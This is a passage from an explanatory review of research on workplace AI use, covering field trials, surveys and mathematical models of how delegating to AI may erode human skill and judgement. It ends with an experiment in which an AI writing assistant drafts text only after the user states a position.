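| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Working time in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (could be chance) | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Writing and reading in Word | 1.6 | +0.1 (could be chance) | +0.2 (could be chance) |

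Regular use means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The researchers could not randomly assign people to use it regularly, so they estimated the effect of regular use by dividing the effect of a licence by the share of people who became regular users because they had one. That share works out to about 36% (1.29 ÷ 3.56). The method assumes that a licence had no effect on people who used Copilot less often. If occasional users also saved some time, the estimate of 3.6 hours is too high.

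People with a licence replied to about as many email conversations as before, and about as quickly, so they seem to have done the same correspondence in less time. Part of the saving may come from how the researchers measured it, because they counted gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails as time spent on email. Someone who reads three short messages ten minutes apart appears to spend over 20 minutes on them, but only a few minutes if she reads them together. Copilot users did start to handle email in fewer, longer batches.

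Meetings hardly changed, even though people used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program. People with a licence were very slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early. In Word, documents with several contributors took 12 days on average to complete, and regular users finished them about three days sooner. Documents that people wrote alone took as long as before. If Copilot had been taking over the writing, one would expect solo documents to speed up too, so Dillon and colleagues suggest that it may have helped people keep track of colleagues' edits.

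The researchers found no sign that people had taken on different work. Those with a licence did not complete noticeably more documents or spend noticeably more time in Word, and they attended similar kinds of meetings. But a worker who spent her saved hours on a spreadsheet or learning to program would look the same in these records as one who spent them thinking. The estimated increases in time spent in Word and Teams account for less than half an hour of the 3.6 hours that regular users saved.

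The trial can detect changes in how people spend their time, but not in who does the thinking, because the researchers never saw the content of anyone's work. For example, the printer firm's expert and its novice might each receive a chain of 20 emails in which a customer asks for a discount. The expert saves ten minutes by having Copilot summarise the chain, then reads the two messages about price and decides to refuse. The novice also saves ten minutes, by sending the reply that Copilot drafts, which grants the discount.

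The saving on email appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the trial, while the share of licence holders who used Copilot in a given week fell from a peak of 55% to about 37%. If people had been steadily getting used to handing over more of their work, they would probably have used it more. Use also depended heavily on the firm, averaging from 6% of weeks at one to 75% at another, and a person's firm was a better predictor of their use than how they had worked before the trial. A company that starts to encourage AI use could therefore produce a change that looks like many individual habits forming at once.

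### Faster tasks and more of them

The mix of tasks did change at an American technology company with 200 employees, where Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley spent eight months studying how people worked with AI. Ye was regularly on site, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. She told Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that employees worked faster but did not finish early. They took on more kinds of work and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. According to ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it*, the company offered all staff AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

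The new work included tasks that colleagues used to do and tasks that nobody would have attempted. Information Age's *AI is making us work harder, not better* reports that product managers began to write code and researchers took on engineering tasks, often with feedback from an AI instead of a colleague. Engineers then spent extra time teaching their colleagues to vibe code. Together, these small experiments widened people's jobs.

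Ye told Counts that people also worked in the gaps in their day, sending prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening when they had an idea. They kept several jobs going at once, running an AI in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Managers and colleagues could come to expect the higher output, which would pressure people to take on even more.

This suggests that drift can occur without growing trust or laziness. In a hypothetical example, an analyst spends three hours gathering figures and writing a report, and one hour deciding what to conclude and checking the result. An assistant reduces the three hours to one. The table shows what happens in an eight-hour day as the number of reports rises.

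| Reports per day | Deciding and checking, per report | Deciding and checking, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2, without the assistant | 60 minutes | 2 hours |
| 4, with the assistant | 60 minutes | 4 hours |
| 5, with the assistant | 36 minutes | 3 hours |
| 6, with the assistant | 20 minutes | 2 hours |

With four reports a day, she thinks about each one as carefully as before, but she now spends half of her day on the most demanding part of the job. With six, she has a third as much time for each report as she used to and will probably accept more of the assistant's conclusions, without ever having decided to let it do the judging. Shaw and Nave's experiment makes it plausible that she would accept more, since people with a 30-second limit seldom rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

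Taking on unfamiliar work can have a similar effect. Suppose a product manager leaves 20% of the decisions in her usual work to an AI, but 60% of her coding decisions, because she knows little about programming. If coding grows from nothing to a quarter of her work, the share of decisions she delegates rises from 20% to 30% (0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60), even though she delegates no more of her usual work than before. This composition effect occurs within one person, so following individuals does not remove it unless researchers also compare the same kinds of task. The added delegation may not be a loss, since she can now build things she could not have built alone.

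Ranganathan and Ye could see people's jobs widen and their pauses disappear, which office software cannot fully record. They could see much less of how carefully people judged each result. Ye warns that constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgement and lead to more errors over time, but the study did not measure this. The interviews relied partly on people's memories of how they had worked before AI, and there was no similar company without AI for comparison.

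Other evidence suggests that using AI does not generally lengthen working hours. In the Copilot trial, people with a licence spent less time on email outside working hours. Dillon and colleagues also cite Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that the spread of chatbots in Denmark had no measurable effect on hours of work or earnings. The results may be compatible, because a person can spend less of the evening on email and more of it prompting an agent, and a technology company where everyone has AI tools is unlike a large firm where one or two people in a team have Copilot. A study of one enthusiastic company over eight months cannot show how often faster tasks lead to more work elsewhere.

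What people report also depends on when researchers ask. Ye found that people talked about momentum and new abilities when they described working with AI moment by moment, but some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. A survey shown right after a successful prompt could miss that strain.

### A software organisation in 2023 and 2025

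In the Copilot trial, the typical worker had only one close colleague with the tool, and Dillon and colleagues thought this might explain why meetings stayed the same. Changing how a team works takes more than one person. *AI Hasn’t Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened once AI was common. The researchers interviewed 15 engineers, project managers and team leads at a mostly remote software organisation in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and 10 of them again in 2025.

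In 2023, the participants complained that people in different roles misunderstood one another, that they could not see a project's goals clearly, and that they often did not know who was accountable for what. Many hoped AI would coordinate projects by clarifying their scope, tracking progress and easing friction between colleagues. Two years later, they had wider access to AI but used it mainly to speed up their own coding, writing and documentation. This had not changed how they worked together, and the problems of accountability and communication remained.

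The culture of the teams had changed. People had come to treat efficiency as a norm and openness about using AI as part of being professional. The new norm of efficiency fits Ye's account of rising expectations, although Xiao and colleagues studied a different organisation and asked about teamwork rather than workload.

These interviews offer little evidence about drift in thinking. In 2023 the participants mostly described what they imagined AI might do, and in 2025 they described what they did with it, so comparing their answers doesn't show whether their practice changed. Detecting drift would have required asking in both years whether the participant or the AI framed a typical task. The participants did keep one relevant belief, that human judgement is irreplaceable.

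Xiao and colleagues also cite a large study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which found that GitHub Copilot shifted open-source developers away from managing shared work and towards writing code themselves. Unlike the office workers in Microsoft's trial, these developers changed their mix of tasks. But that change doesn't show whether they were doing more of their own thinking or less.

### A fall in willingness to delegate

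A study summarised by the podcast network WRKdefined surveyed more than 1,000 people in the United States six times over ten months. They became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The decline was pronounced in personal contexts, especially for activities that mattered to people, while delegation of professional writing stayed relatively stable.

This is almost certainly the panel described in *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*, from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. The surveys ran every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. To measure willingness to use AI, Luther and Kimmerle explain in *Handing over the Pen?*, the panel had participants read descriptions of eight writing tasks, some personal and some professional, and choose on a four-point scale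 how much help they would want from an AI. In the first survey, people who found AI more trustworthy or more humanlike wanted more help, but those who found it more intelligent did not.

The figures for professional writing are the most relevant to work, and they stayed stable. If using AI gradually made people more willing to hand over their writing, ten months should have been long enough to see at least a small rise. But a stable average can hide individual changes that cancel out. If 200 people became one point more willing and another 200 became one point less willing, the average would stay the same.

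The fall in willingness to use AI for personal writing may have little to do with delegating thought. Someone can decide that a letter of condolence ought to come from her, however well an AI could write it. WRKdefined interprets the overall pattern as calibration, with people adjusting their reliance to what AI is good for. A survey of preferences cannot establish this, because it does not measure how well AI did the tasks. Models were improving over the same ten months, so people who became less willing to use them might have been moving further from the right level of reliance.

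People may also delegate more or less than they say they would. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a plan to use the panel to test whether people who intend to delegate more go on to do so. The planned analysis compares each person with their own average. If someone's trust in AI averages 4 over the six surveys and is 5 in March, the analysis uses the difference of +1. This removes permanent differences between trusting and distrustful people and leaves only change within individuals. Studying drift requires this kind of analysis, but the outcome is the number of tasks that people report having an AI complete, which doesn't show who framed or judged those tasks.

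IWM's *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026) summarises Ehrhardt's doctoral thesis, which found that trust, willingness to delegate and actual use are related but distinct. *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human-AI interactions*, a dissertation from the Netherlands, likewise found that people's beliefs about an AI and their reliance on it change differently over time. A person can trust an assistant less than before and still use it more, for instance because her workload has grown.

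In other studies, by contrast, people became more willing to delegate. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people who used an agent to help organise events became more comfortable letting it plan. Their average ratings rose from about 5 to about 6.5 out of 7 for tasks such as tracking progress and working out the next step. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cites further long-term studies in which people became more willing to delegate as AI improved. The organisers rated one tool they had used for their own task, whereas the panel's broad sample answered questions about AI in general. People may become more willing to delegate to a tool that has worked for them while becoming more reluctant to let AI into the rest of their lives.

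### Agent users and cognitive tasks

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and researchers at Harvard studied people who used an agent that can act for them in a web browser. Over time, its users moved towards more cognitive tasks, which might mean they were delegating more of their thinking.

But the subject of a request does not show who did the thinking. Suppose a user starts by having the agent fill in an online order and later asks it about the market for office printers. She might have it collect ten articles, then read them herself and decide what they imply. Or she might ask it for a conclusion and forward that to her manager. Both requests count as more cognitive than the order, but only the second leaves the judgement to the agent. Even the first could be a step towards delegation if she used to choose the articles herself.

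The users also differed from the general workforce. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools available to agents, notes in its review of earlier research that people in knowledge-intensive occupations accounted for most use of Perplexity's browser agent. Such people have more cognitive work to bring to an agent, and as they learn what it can do, they may start to use it for their jobs as well as for errands. The result therefore shows a change in tasks, which is compatible with drift in either direction.

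### Attrition, new models and novelty

Even when the same people appear to have changed, the cause may be something other than their habits. People leave a study, the AI improves, and the novelty of a new tool wears off. These explanations apply differently to each of the five main studies.

| Study | Who left | How the AI changed | How novelty could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot trial | People who gave up on Copilot stayed in the records | Updates to Copilot reached only those with a licence | Use peaked early and then settled |
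| Technology company | Staff who disliked the faster pace could leave | New agents could make it easier to run several jobs at once | Excitement encouraged people to try new work |
| Software organisation | 5 of the 15 participants did not return | ChatGPT was new in 2023, and agents were widely available by 2025 | The first interviews recorded early hopes |
| US panel | 573 of the 1,007 participants were missing from the last survey | Models improved while willingness fell | Early enthusiasm could wear off |
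| Perplexity users | Those who gave up never became long-term users | The agent could become better at harder tasks | People could try simple errands first |

Attrition is the greatest problem for the panel, which lost 57% of its participants. IWM invited only people from the first survey to the later ones, so only departures could change who was in the sample. As with the people who gave up on Claude, those who left may have differed from those who stayed. If the participants most willing to delegate dropped out most often, average willingness would fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

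That explanation does not easily account for the contrast between personal and professional writing, because the same people answered both kinds of question. Departures could produce the contrast only if the people who left had been unusually willing to delegate personal writing but not professional writing. Boredom with long surveys, the most obvious reason for leaving, would not have that effect. IWM's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* also offered $10 to anyone who completed all six surveys, which gave people who had lost interest in AI a reason to stay.

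Adding participants during a study can create the opposite problem. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys over six months on how AI affects problem-solving. The first survey had 21 participants and the second had 36. At least 15 of the 36 were new, so a difference between the two averages could come entirely from them.

New models are harder to rule out, because everyone who stays in a study usually receives them at the same time. The Copilot trial partly controls for this, since workers with and without a licence could both use improved versions of ChatGPT. But updates to Copilot itself mainly affected workers with a licence, so a change in their behaviour during the trial could have come from the updates as easily as from experience. For the panel, better models make the fall in willingness more surprising, since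 one would expect them to have raised it. But the survey's definition of AI included Siri and Alexa as well as ChatGPT and Claude, so a participant could have had one product in mind in September and another the following July.

When a tool is new, people may try it for everything and then drop most of those uses. The early peak in Copilot use probably reflects this, along with the introductory training that some firms gave. Weekly use held steady in the last two of the six months, which suggests that the novelty had mostly worn off by then. It may not have worn off in eight months at the technology company, where the tools kept changing and gave people new things to try.

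The first weeks can also have lasting effects. The Dutch dissertation found that some early experiences anchor people's behaviour, so they adjust slowly when a system's performance changes and may rely on it too much for a while. Researchers who exclude the first month of data as a novelty effect could therefore miss the period when a habit formed.

It is still unclear how people's limits on what they delegate to AI change with experience. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people judged hypothetical tasks, and the paper recommends longer studies of whether they keep the same limits after an AI has succeeded or failed.

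A trial could separate the effect of experience from the effect of new models by starting people at different times. Suppose a firm randomly gives an assistant to 400 employees in January and to another 400 in July. In August everyone uses the same version, but half have seven months' experience and half have one. Researchers could then give both groups the same assignments and record whether the employee or the assistant frames the problem and proposes the conclusion, and whether anyone checks it. If the January group handed over more of those steps, new models could not explain the difference. The researchers would still have to count the people who had stopped using the assistant, and wait until the July group was past its first few weeks before comparing the two.

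## Mathematical models of growing reliance

The longest of the workplace studies covered two years, and none tracked both how much work people delegated and how well they could work alone. Several researchers have instead written equations for how the two might affect each other over a career. These models show what would happen if people learned, forgot and delegated as the researchers assume. They aren't evidence that anyone is losing skill, but they help identify what is worth measuring.

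### The practice-loss loop

The models share a feedback loop. A person who delegates a task practices it less, so her skill declines. The AI then looks better by comparison, and she delegates more. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) adds the condition that the skill must fade without use. Bainbridge raised a similar concern in 1983, describing an "irony of automation" in which the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents.

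An example with invented numbers shows how the loop can give a temporary change a lasting effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, an analyst's skill at forecasting sales is 0.70, and the AI's net value (the quality of its forecasts minus the cost of using it) is 0.65. She delegates whenever the AI's net value exceeds her skill, and each period of delegation reduces her skill by 5%. At first she makes the forecasts herself. Then her company gives the AI better data, its net value rises to 0.75, and she starts to delegate. Later the company loses access to the data, and the AI's net value returns to 0.65. If she has delegated for at least two periods by then, her skill has fallen below 0.65, so she keeps delegating.

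| | AI at 0.75 for one period | AI at 0.75 for two periods |
|---|---|---|
| Her skill afterwards | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.70 × 0.95² ≈ 0.632 |
| Compared with the AI at 0.65 | Higher, so she resumes the work | Lower, so she keeps delegating |

After two periods, the AI is only as good as it was when she preferred to do the work herself, but she keeps delegating. Delegating gained her 0.05 in each of those periods. She now gets 0.05 less per period than the 0.70 she would have managed if she had never stopped doing the work herself, so after two more periods the losses cancel the gain.

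Her rule is also short-sighted. Suppose practice would raise her skill by 5% a period until it was back at 0.70. If she took the work back, she would do worse than the AI by 0.018 in the first period, then better by 0.013 in the second and 0.047 in the third. Someone who compares only today's results would keep delegating, while someone who looks three periods ahead would take the work back. The two best-developed models differ on this point, since people react to current results in one and plan ahead in the other.

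### Reacting to current results

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces many similar tasks and gives some of them to an AI. Two quantities change over time: her skill when working alone (s, from 0 to 1) and the share of tasks she delegates (p, also from 0 to 1). The AI's skill, a, stays fixed. In slightly simplified notation, the update rules are:

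rate of change of skill = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

rate of change of delegation = c × p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first rule, (1 − p)(1 − s) is what she learns from the tasks she does herself, and it shrinks as she has less left to learn. The term Δps is what she forgets by delegating, at a rate set by Δ. In the second rule, (1 − s)² is the loss from her own mistakes and (1 − a)² is the loss from the AI's. She delegates more when the AI's loss is smaller than hers and less when it is larger, and c sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

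If she always delegated the same share of her tasks, her skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. With Δ = 2, the value used in most of the paper's charts, a constant share of 30% would leave her skill at about 0.54. When the share responds to results, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation, and which one she reaches depends on where she started.

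If her skill and the AI's are both 0.5, again with Δ = 2, she ends up fully skilled if she starts by delegating less than a third of her tasks, and eventually loses her skill if she starts with more than a third. With an AI at 0.8, and c at the paper's usual value of 3, the same person would have to start below about 3% to end up fully skilled. A better AI leads more people to the low-skill outcome because they take longer to outperform it. Novices are the most vulnerable, but experts who delegate heavily enough can also lose their skill.

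Huang and Vishnoi also prove that someone who starts out less skilled than the AI will, from some point on, perform worse than if she had never had it. The proof generously assumes that everyone who works without AI eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any AI that makes mistakes. It doesn't apply to jobs where even experts level off below the AI, and in those jobs delegating could raise output permanently.

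The complete loss of skill also depends on the model's assumptions, because in the basic version people learn nothing from the AI's work. Huang and Vishnoi tried a version in which they do. If the AI's skill level is 0.5 and a delegating user learns from it as strongly as she forgets, her skill in the low outcome is 0.25 instead of 0. The model still had two outcomes in this version, and also when the researchers let the AI improve, gave people two skills or let them misjudge the AI, though they checked several of these versions only by simulation.

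In another version, the AI's results depend partly on the user's skill. But the assisted result always falls between the user's level and the AI's, so anyone better than the AI still does worse by using it. This version therefore excludes what most people mean by augmentation, where an expert achieves more with the AI than either could alone.

### Planning ahead

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, include that case. In their model, a worker with skill S gives a share u of her work to the AI, and her output is:

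output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first part is the work she still does herself. In the second part, α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and β measures how much its contribution grows with the user's skill. Delegation has diminishing returns, represented by γ, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. Drafting reports from a template has a high α and a low β. Work on a client's strategy has a low α and a high β, because the AI mainly helps people who know what to ask. The same AI model can have different values of α and β depending on how people use it.

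Skill follows a simpler rule than in Huang and Vishnoi's model:

rate of change of skill = κ × [potential × (1 − u) − S]

A worker who delegates half her work therefore ends up with half her potential skill. The recovery rate, κ, sets how fast she both forgets and relearns.

The last step of the loop doesn't hold for every job, because whether the loop reinforces itself depends on β. If β is above 1, skilled workers gain most from AI, so a worker who delegates too much loses skill, finds the AI less useful and goes back to practising. If β is below 1, the least skilled gain most, so losing skill makes delegation more attractive. When this effect is strong enough, workers split permanently into two groups. In one of the paper's examples, those who start with less than a third of their potential lose all their skill, while the rest reach their full potential with the same tool.

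Depending on these values, a job falls into one of five regimes.

| Regime | Long-run value compared with no AI | Caosun and Aral's example |
|---|---|---|
| No adoption | The same | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| Partial use, worse off | Lower | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting |
| Full automation, worse off | Lower, and skill falls to zero | Customer-service scripting |
| Partial use, better off | Higher | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
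| Full automation, better off | Higher, though skill falls to zero | Data entry, templated correspondence |

The examples are only illustrations, since Caosun and Aral did not measure α or β in any of these jobs.

In both of the worse-off regimes, people adopt the AI knowing exactly what will happen. The values from one of the paper's charts (β = 1, γ = 1, κ = 0.3 a year, a potential of 1 and a discount rate of 10% a year), with α set to 1, show why. The best policy is then to delegate an eighth of the work. Output jumps by 11% at once, because the worker has the AI and still has all her skill. As her skill declines towards 0.875, her output falls too, dropping below its pre-AI level after about seven years and eventually settling 1.6% below it.

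A worker who discounts the future at 10% a year should still adopt the tool, since the early gains are worth more to her than the later losses. Even with no discounting, the losses would take about 27 years to cancel out the gains. Many workers would have retired by then, so adopting the tool can still make sense even if output ends up lower.

Caosun and Aral reserve the term "augmentation trap" for deployments that leave the worker worse off over the whole period, by her own standards. In the model, this can happen when a manager with a shorter horizon decides how much she delegates, or when she values her skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as being able to change jobs. It can't happen to a worker who decides for herself. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years has the worker delegate 26% of her work, whereas a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. Her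 skill settles at about 75% of its potential instead of 86%.

Competition for staff could reduce this conflict. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models firms that pay similar wages and attract workers by offering jobs that build skill. These firms have a reason to keep people involved in the work even when the AI does it better. But that reason is strongest for workers already close to the AI's level, so competition may do little for beginners.

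### Indices of dependence and drift

To test any of these models, researchers would have to measure reliance and unaided skill in the same people. Di Santi and Florida would track skill with their drift rate. For reliance, they propose a dependency ratio:

dependency ratio = AI's score alone ÷ joint score

Di Santi and Florida also define a "human reliance index", which is 1 minus this ratio. In their example, an engineer diagnoses 70% of faults correctly, the AI 80%, and the two together 92%, so the ratio is 0.87 and the index is 0.13. They treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1 as AI-dominated, with a risk of delegation.

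But the ratio does not account for how much the person used the AI. An engineer who ignored the AI and got 80% right by herself would have a ratio of 1.0 and appear completely dependent. Similarly, when Di Santi and Florida tested their measures on 1,000 simulated workers, those who used minimal AI had a ratio of 1.48, while those who delegated everything had a ratio of 1.00. They explain that values above 1 indicate poor joint performance, not dependence, but in that case the ratio cannot measure dependence by itself. Huang and Vishnoi suggest more directly measuring the share of tasks people hand over, and estimating skill from occasional tasks done without AI.

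The drift rate can also be misleading. Simulated workers who delegated everything had minimal skill left by the end, yet their drift rate was almost zero in the final measurements, presumably because they had little left to lose. An employer who began testing after several years of AI use might find no drift and miss an earlier decline. Interpreting the drift rate therefore requires knowing the level of skill and having a score from before people started using the AI.

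The simulation's results also depend heavily on its equations. Di Santi and Florida first assumed that whenever a worker used the AI, the result was simply the AI's. In 2,640 combinations of settings, the worker and the AI together never outperformed the better of the two alone, even when the researchers removed all loss of skill. The researchers then added a term that let the worker's own skill improve the result, and the pair outperformed both in 46% of 1,215 runs, though never with an AI that was 90% reliable. They have not tested the indices on people, so it is unknown whether real pairs of workers and assistants behave like the first version or the second.

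### How fast skills fade and return

None of the researchers measured how fast workers lose skill when they delegate to an AI. Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as a guide to qualitative patterns and did not calibrate it to human behaviour. In Di Santi and Florida's simulation, workers learn almost 50 times faster alone than with AI because the researchers chose those rates. Realistic rates can't be estimated from the experiments in which people lost access to the AI either, since most lasted minutes.

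At Caosun and Aral's recovery rate of 0.3 a year, half of any change in skill takes about 2.3 years. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, derives a much faster rate from a review of 53 studies of skill loss. Half of the eventual loss came within about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. But people in those studies stopped using the skill completely after training, whereas an experienced worker who uses an assistant usually still does part of the job.

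Faster forgetting reduces the problem Caosun and Aral describe. With a recovery rate of 0.3 and the other values from the earlier example, a worker ends up with lower output if α is between 0.75 and 1.25. If her skill changes faster, with a half-life of 48 days, that range shrinks to between about 0.98 and 1.02. She notices the loss soon enough to factor it into her decision, and she can regain the skill as quickly as she lost it. Slow losses are more dangerous because they appear after she has already benefited from the decision.

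The models also differ on how people recover lost skills. In Caosun and Aral's model, people only have to start practising again. In Krakauer's, competence collapses once the availability of an easily understood tool exceeds about 87% of its maximum, and returns only when availability falls below about 38%. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, assumes that people need some remaining ability, along with mentors and established routines, to rebuild what they have lost, so once ability falls below a certain level, taking the AI away is not enough to restore it.

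There is little evidence for these points of no return. Krakauer rates the evidence that unused skills decay as strong, but the evidence for the model's two stable states as only moderate and indirect, since it comes mainly from pilots who avoid flying by hand as they lose confidence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis and an open question.

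### Skills gained by delegating

The basic models count delegation only as lost practice. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* points out that people who delegate may also get better at supervising. Caosun and Aral accept that a programmer who hands over routine coding could become better at designing systems or evaluating an AI's output, and that this could leave her better off even in a regime where they classify users as worse off. Expert users of coding agents get better results, which suggests that such skills are valuable, but not that people acquire them by delegating.

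Skill may also rise and fall repeatedly. *SCAN* (2026) describes a person who learns a task with an AI's help, begins to delegate it once she knows it well, loses some of her skill and has to become involved again. Someone who tested her only while she was delegating would see steady decline.

Caosun and Aral keep α and β fixed in their equations, but they note that people who have used a system for a long time may stop examining what it produces. Their skill then contributes less to the result, and β falls. This drift can occur without any change in the task, the tool or the share of work given to the AI. An arrangement that began in the fourth regime, with the worker better off, could end up in the second.

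### Whether an unused skill is a loss

Losing a skill seems to do no harm if the AI is always available and always better at it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) acknowledges that delegation can be harmless when the AI is reliable and people need the skill only in limited situations. In Caosun and Aral's fifth regime, for example, skill disappears but output still rises. Defenders of the extended mind would add that testing people without the AI leaves out part of the system that does the thinking.

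One reply is that people need the skill when the AI fails. Suppose a worker has 1,000 tasks a year and the AI fails on ten of them. The AI's results are otherwise worth 0.90 each and hers 0.70, but without practice hers would fall to 0.40. Losing the skill would reduce the value of her work by 0.30 on each of the ten failures, or 3 in total. If she could keep it by doing 100 tasks herself, she would give up 0.20 on each, or 20 in total. Keeping the skill is therefore worthwhile only if the failures matter at least about seven times as much as ordinary tasks. They may well matter that much in an aircraft or a hospital, but probably not in most office correspondence. The reply also weakens as AI becomes more reliable, although Singh and colleagues note that people then get fewer chances to practise for the failures that remain.

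Battu gives a different reason to keep unused skills: their value may appear only when the work changes. A sales team can do well for years using AI for a familiar routine, then find that it no longer knows how to look for alternatives when customers start buying differently. In Battu's model, an AI that helps people explore more possibilities builds this ability instead. A good enough AI might also adapt to the change sooner than the team would.

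Neither reply holds if the AI never fails and adapts to everything. Even then, someone has to decide what the AI should be better at. An AI may predict more accurately than any manager how many printers a firm would sell at each price, but that doesn't settle whether the firm should accept lower profits this year to keep its oldest customers. To choose, a manager has to understand what each option would cost and whom it would affect. Someone must also establish that the AI's predictions are better, but the firm can do this by comparing them with actual sales, so not every user needs to be able to check them.

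People can choose goals and judge results without having every skill that went into the work. The printer firm's expert can forget how to build a spreadsheet without losing much, but she needs to know that list prices are misleading when large customers get discounts. Otherwise, she won't ask for the right comparison or notice a wrong one. She probably learned this by compiling such comparisons herself. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* similarly argues that experts direct AI well because they spent their careers learning what to ask and where a confident answer is likely to be wrong.

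If that judgement survives once the practice stops, the expert can delegate safely, but the novice still needs a way to acquire it. Krakauer's model supports this possibility for tools whose workings people can understand: an adult who learned arithmetic before getting a calculator keeps the skill, while a child who starts with the calculator never develops it. If judgement fades too, the expert also needs regular practice.

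The models can't settle this because they do not represent judging as a separate skill. Researchers could test people who delegate at the start and end of a year, both on doing the work without AI and on finding planted errors in work an AI had done. If only their scores on unaided work fell, they would have lost a skill they could do without, at least while the AI was available. If both scores fell, they would also be losing the ability to tell whether the AI was right.

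## Ways tested to keep people doing the thinking

If delegating leads people to delegate more, as in many of the mathematical models, it makes sense to step in before a habit forms. Most of the interventions researchers have tested add friction, a deliberate obstacle between the user and the AI's answer, such as a question to answer first, a form to fill in, a wait or a price. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work on pauses in conversation, in which too little friction left users skimming and too much burdened them. What the obstacle requires people to do also matters, because someone can wait 30 seconds without thinking.

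### Taking a position before the AI drafts

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a writing assistant that drafted text only after the user had begun an argument. Their 398 participants, nearly all graduates, wrote at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using summaries of two sources in favour and two against.

The assistant, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a coaching mode, which helped people develop their own ideas, and a drafting mode, which wrote text for them. In the Engage-to-Unlock condition, people started in coaching mode. Software checked their essay as they typed and unlocked the drafting mode once it detected a position and at least one supporting argument. A sentence such as "Firms should try a four-day week, because rested staff make fewer mistakes" would probably have been enough.

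One comparison group had no AI, and another had the drafting mode from the start but no coach. People in a "time-matched" group began with the coach and were due to get the drafting mode after the same delay as someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of what they themselves had written by then. This group was meant to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting.

Then, without AI help, everyone judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions it didn't support. This second task measures how well people judge an AI's work, an ability the mathematical models leave out.

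| | No AI | Drafting from the start | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 98 | 107 | 94 |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Requests to the assistant | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of the essay copied from the assistant | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Flawed passages spotted | 45% | 49% | 49% | 53% |

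People in the Engage-to-Unlock group spent about five minutes longer writing than those who could have the assistant draft text from the start, but about five minutes less judging the passages. They copied much less and asked the assistant for more. About 81% of their requests went to the coach, and fewer than half of those who unlocked the drafting mode ever used it.

They were no better at spotting flaws, and every group missed about half of them. When they spotted one, they correctly classified it as an error of evidence or reasoning 90% of the time, compared with 78% for people who had drafting from the start. Nobody rated the quality of the essays, so the experiment can't show whether the extra five minutes of writing improved the argument.

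Su and colleagues suggest that people who delegated the writing put off understanding the subject and had to catch up when they judged the passages. This explanation is less convincing because the group without AI did all their own thinking and still took 21 minutes over the passages, nearly as long as people who could delegate from the start. Something other than writing unaided must have made the Engage-to-Unlock group faster, perhaps the conversations with the coach.

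The standard chatbot also had no coaching mode, so the lower rate of copying may come from the coach, the delay, or having to take a position. The time-matched group copied just as little, so the requirement to take a position probably wasn't the main cause.

That group was an imperfect control, though. Su and colleagues recruited its members later instead of assigning them at random, and 34 of the 94 did not receive the drafting mode before submitting their essays, 14 of them because of a software fault. Of the 60 who did, 16 still had an empty page.

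### Order as a boundary

Engage-to-Unlock applies the test of who formed a view first, and the draft keeps a record of that view. But a person can still write down a position and then ignore it, as the printer firm's novice ignored his opening opinion that the printers were too expensive. If he had added a reason, he would have unlocked the drafting mode and could still have accepted the opposite conclusion.

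The rule might help the expert more. She chose the data and the question, but she read the recommended 5% price cut before she had a price of her own in mind. Having to write down her own price first would have given her something to compare the recommendation with. Since she has already framed the question, the obstacle is useful just before the conclusion.

The AI coach also makes it unclear how much of the thinking was the participants' own. They could discuss the subject with it before writing anything, so the first idea in an essay may have come from that discussion. The interface ensured only that people wrote before the assistant did.

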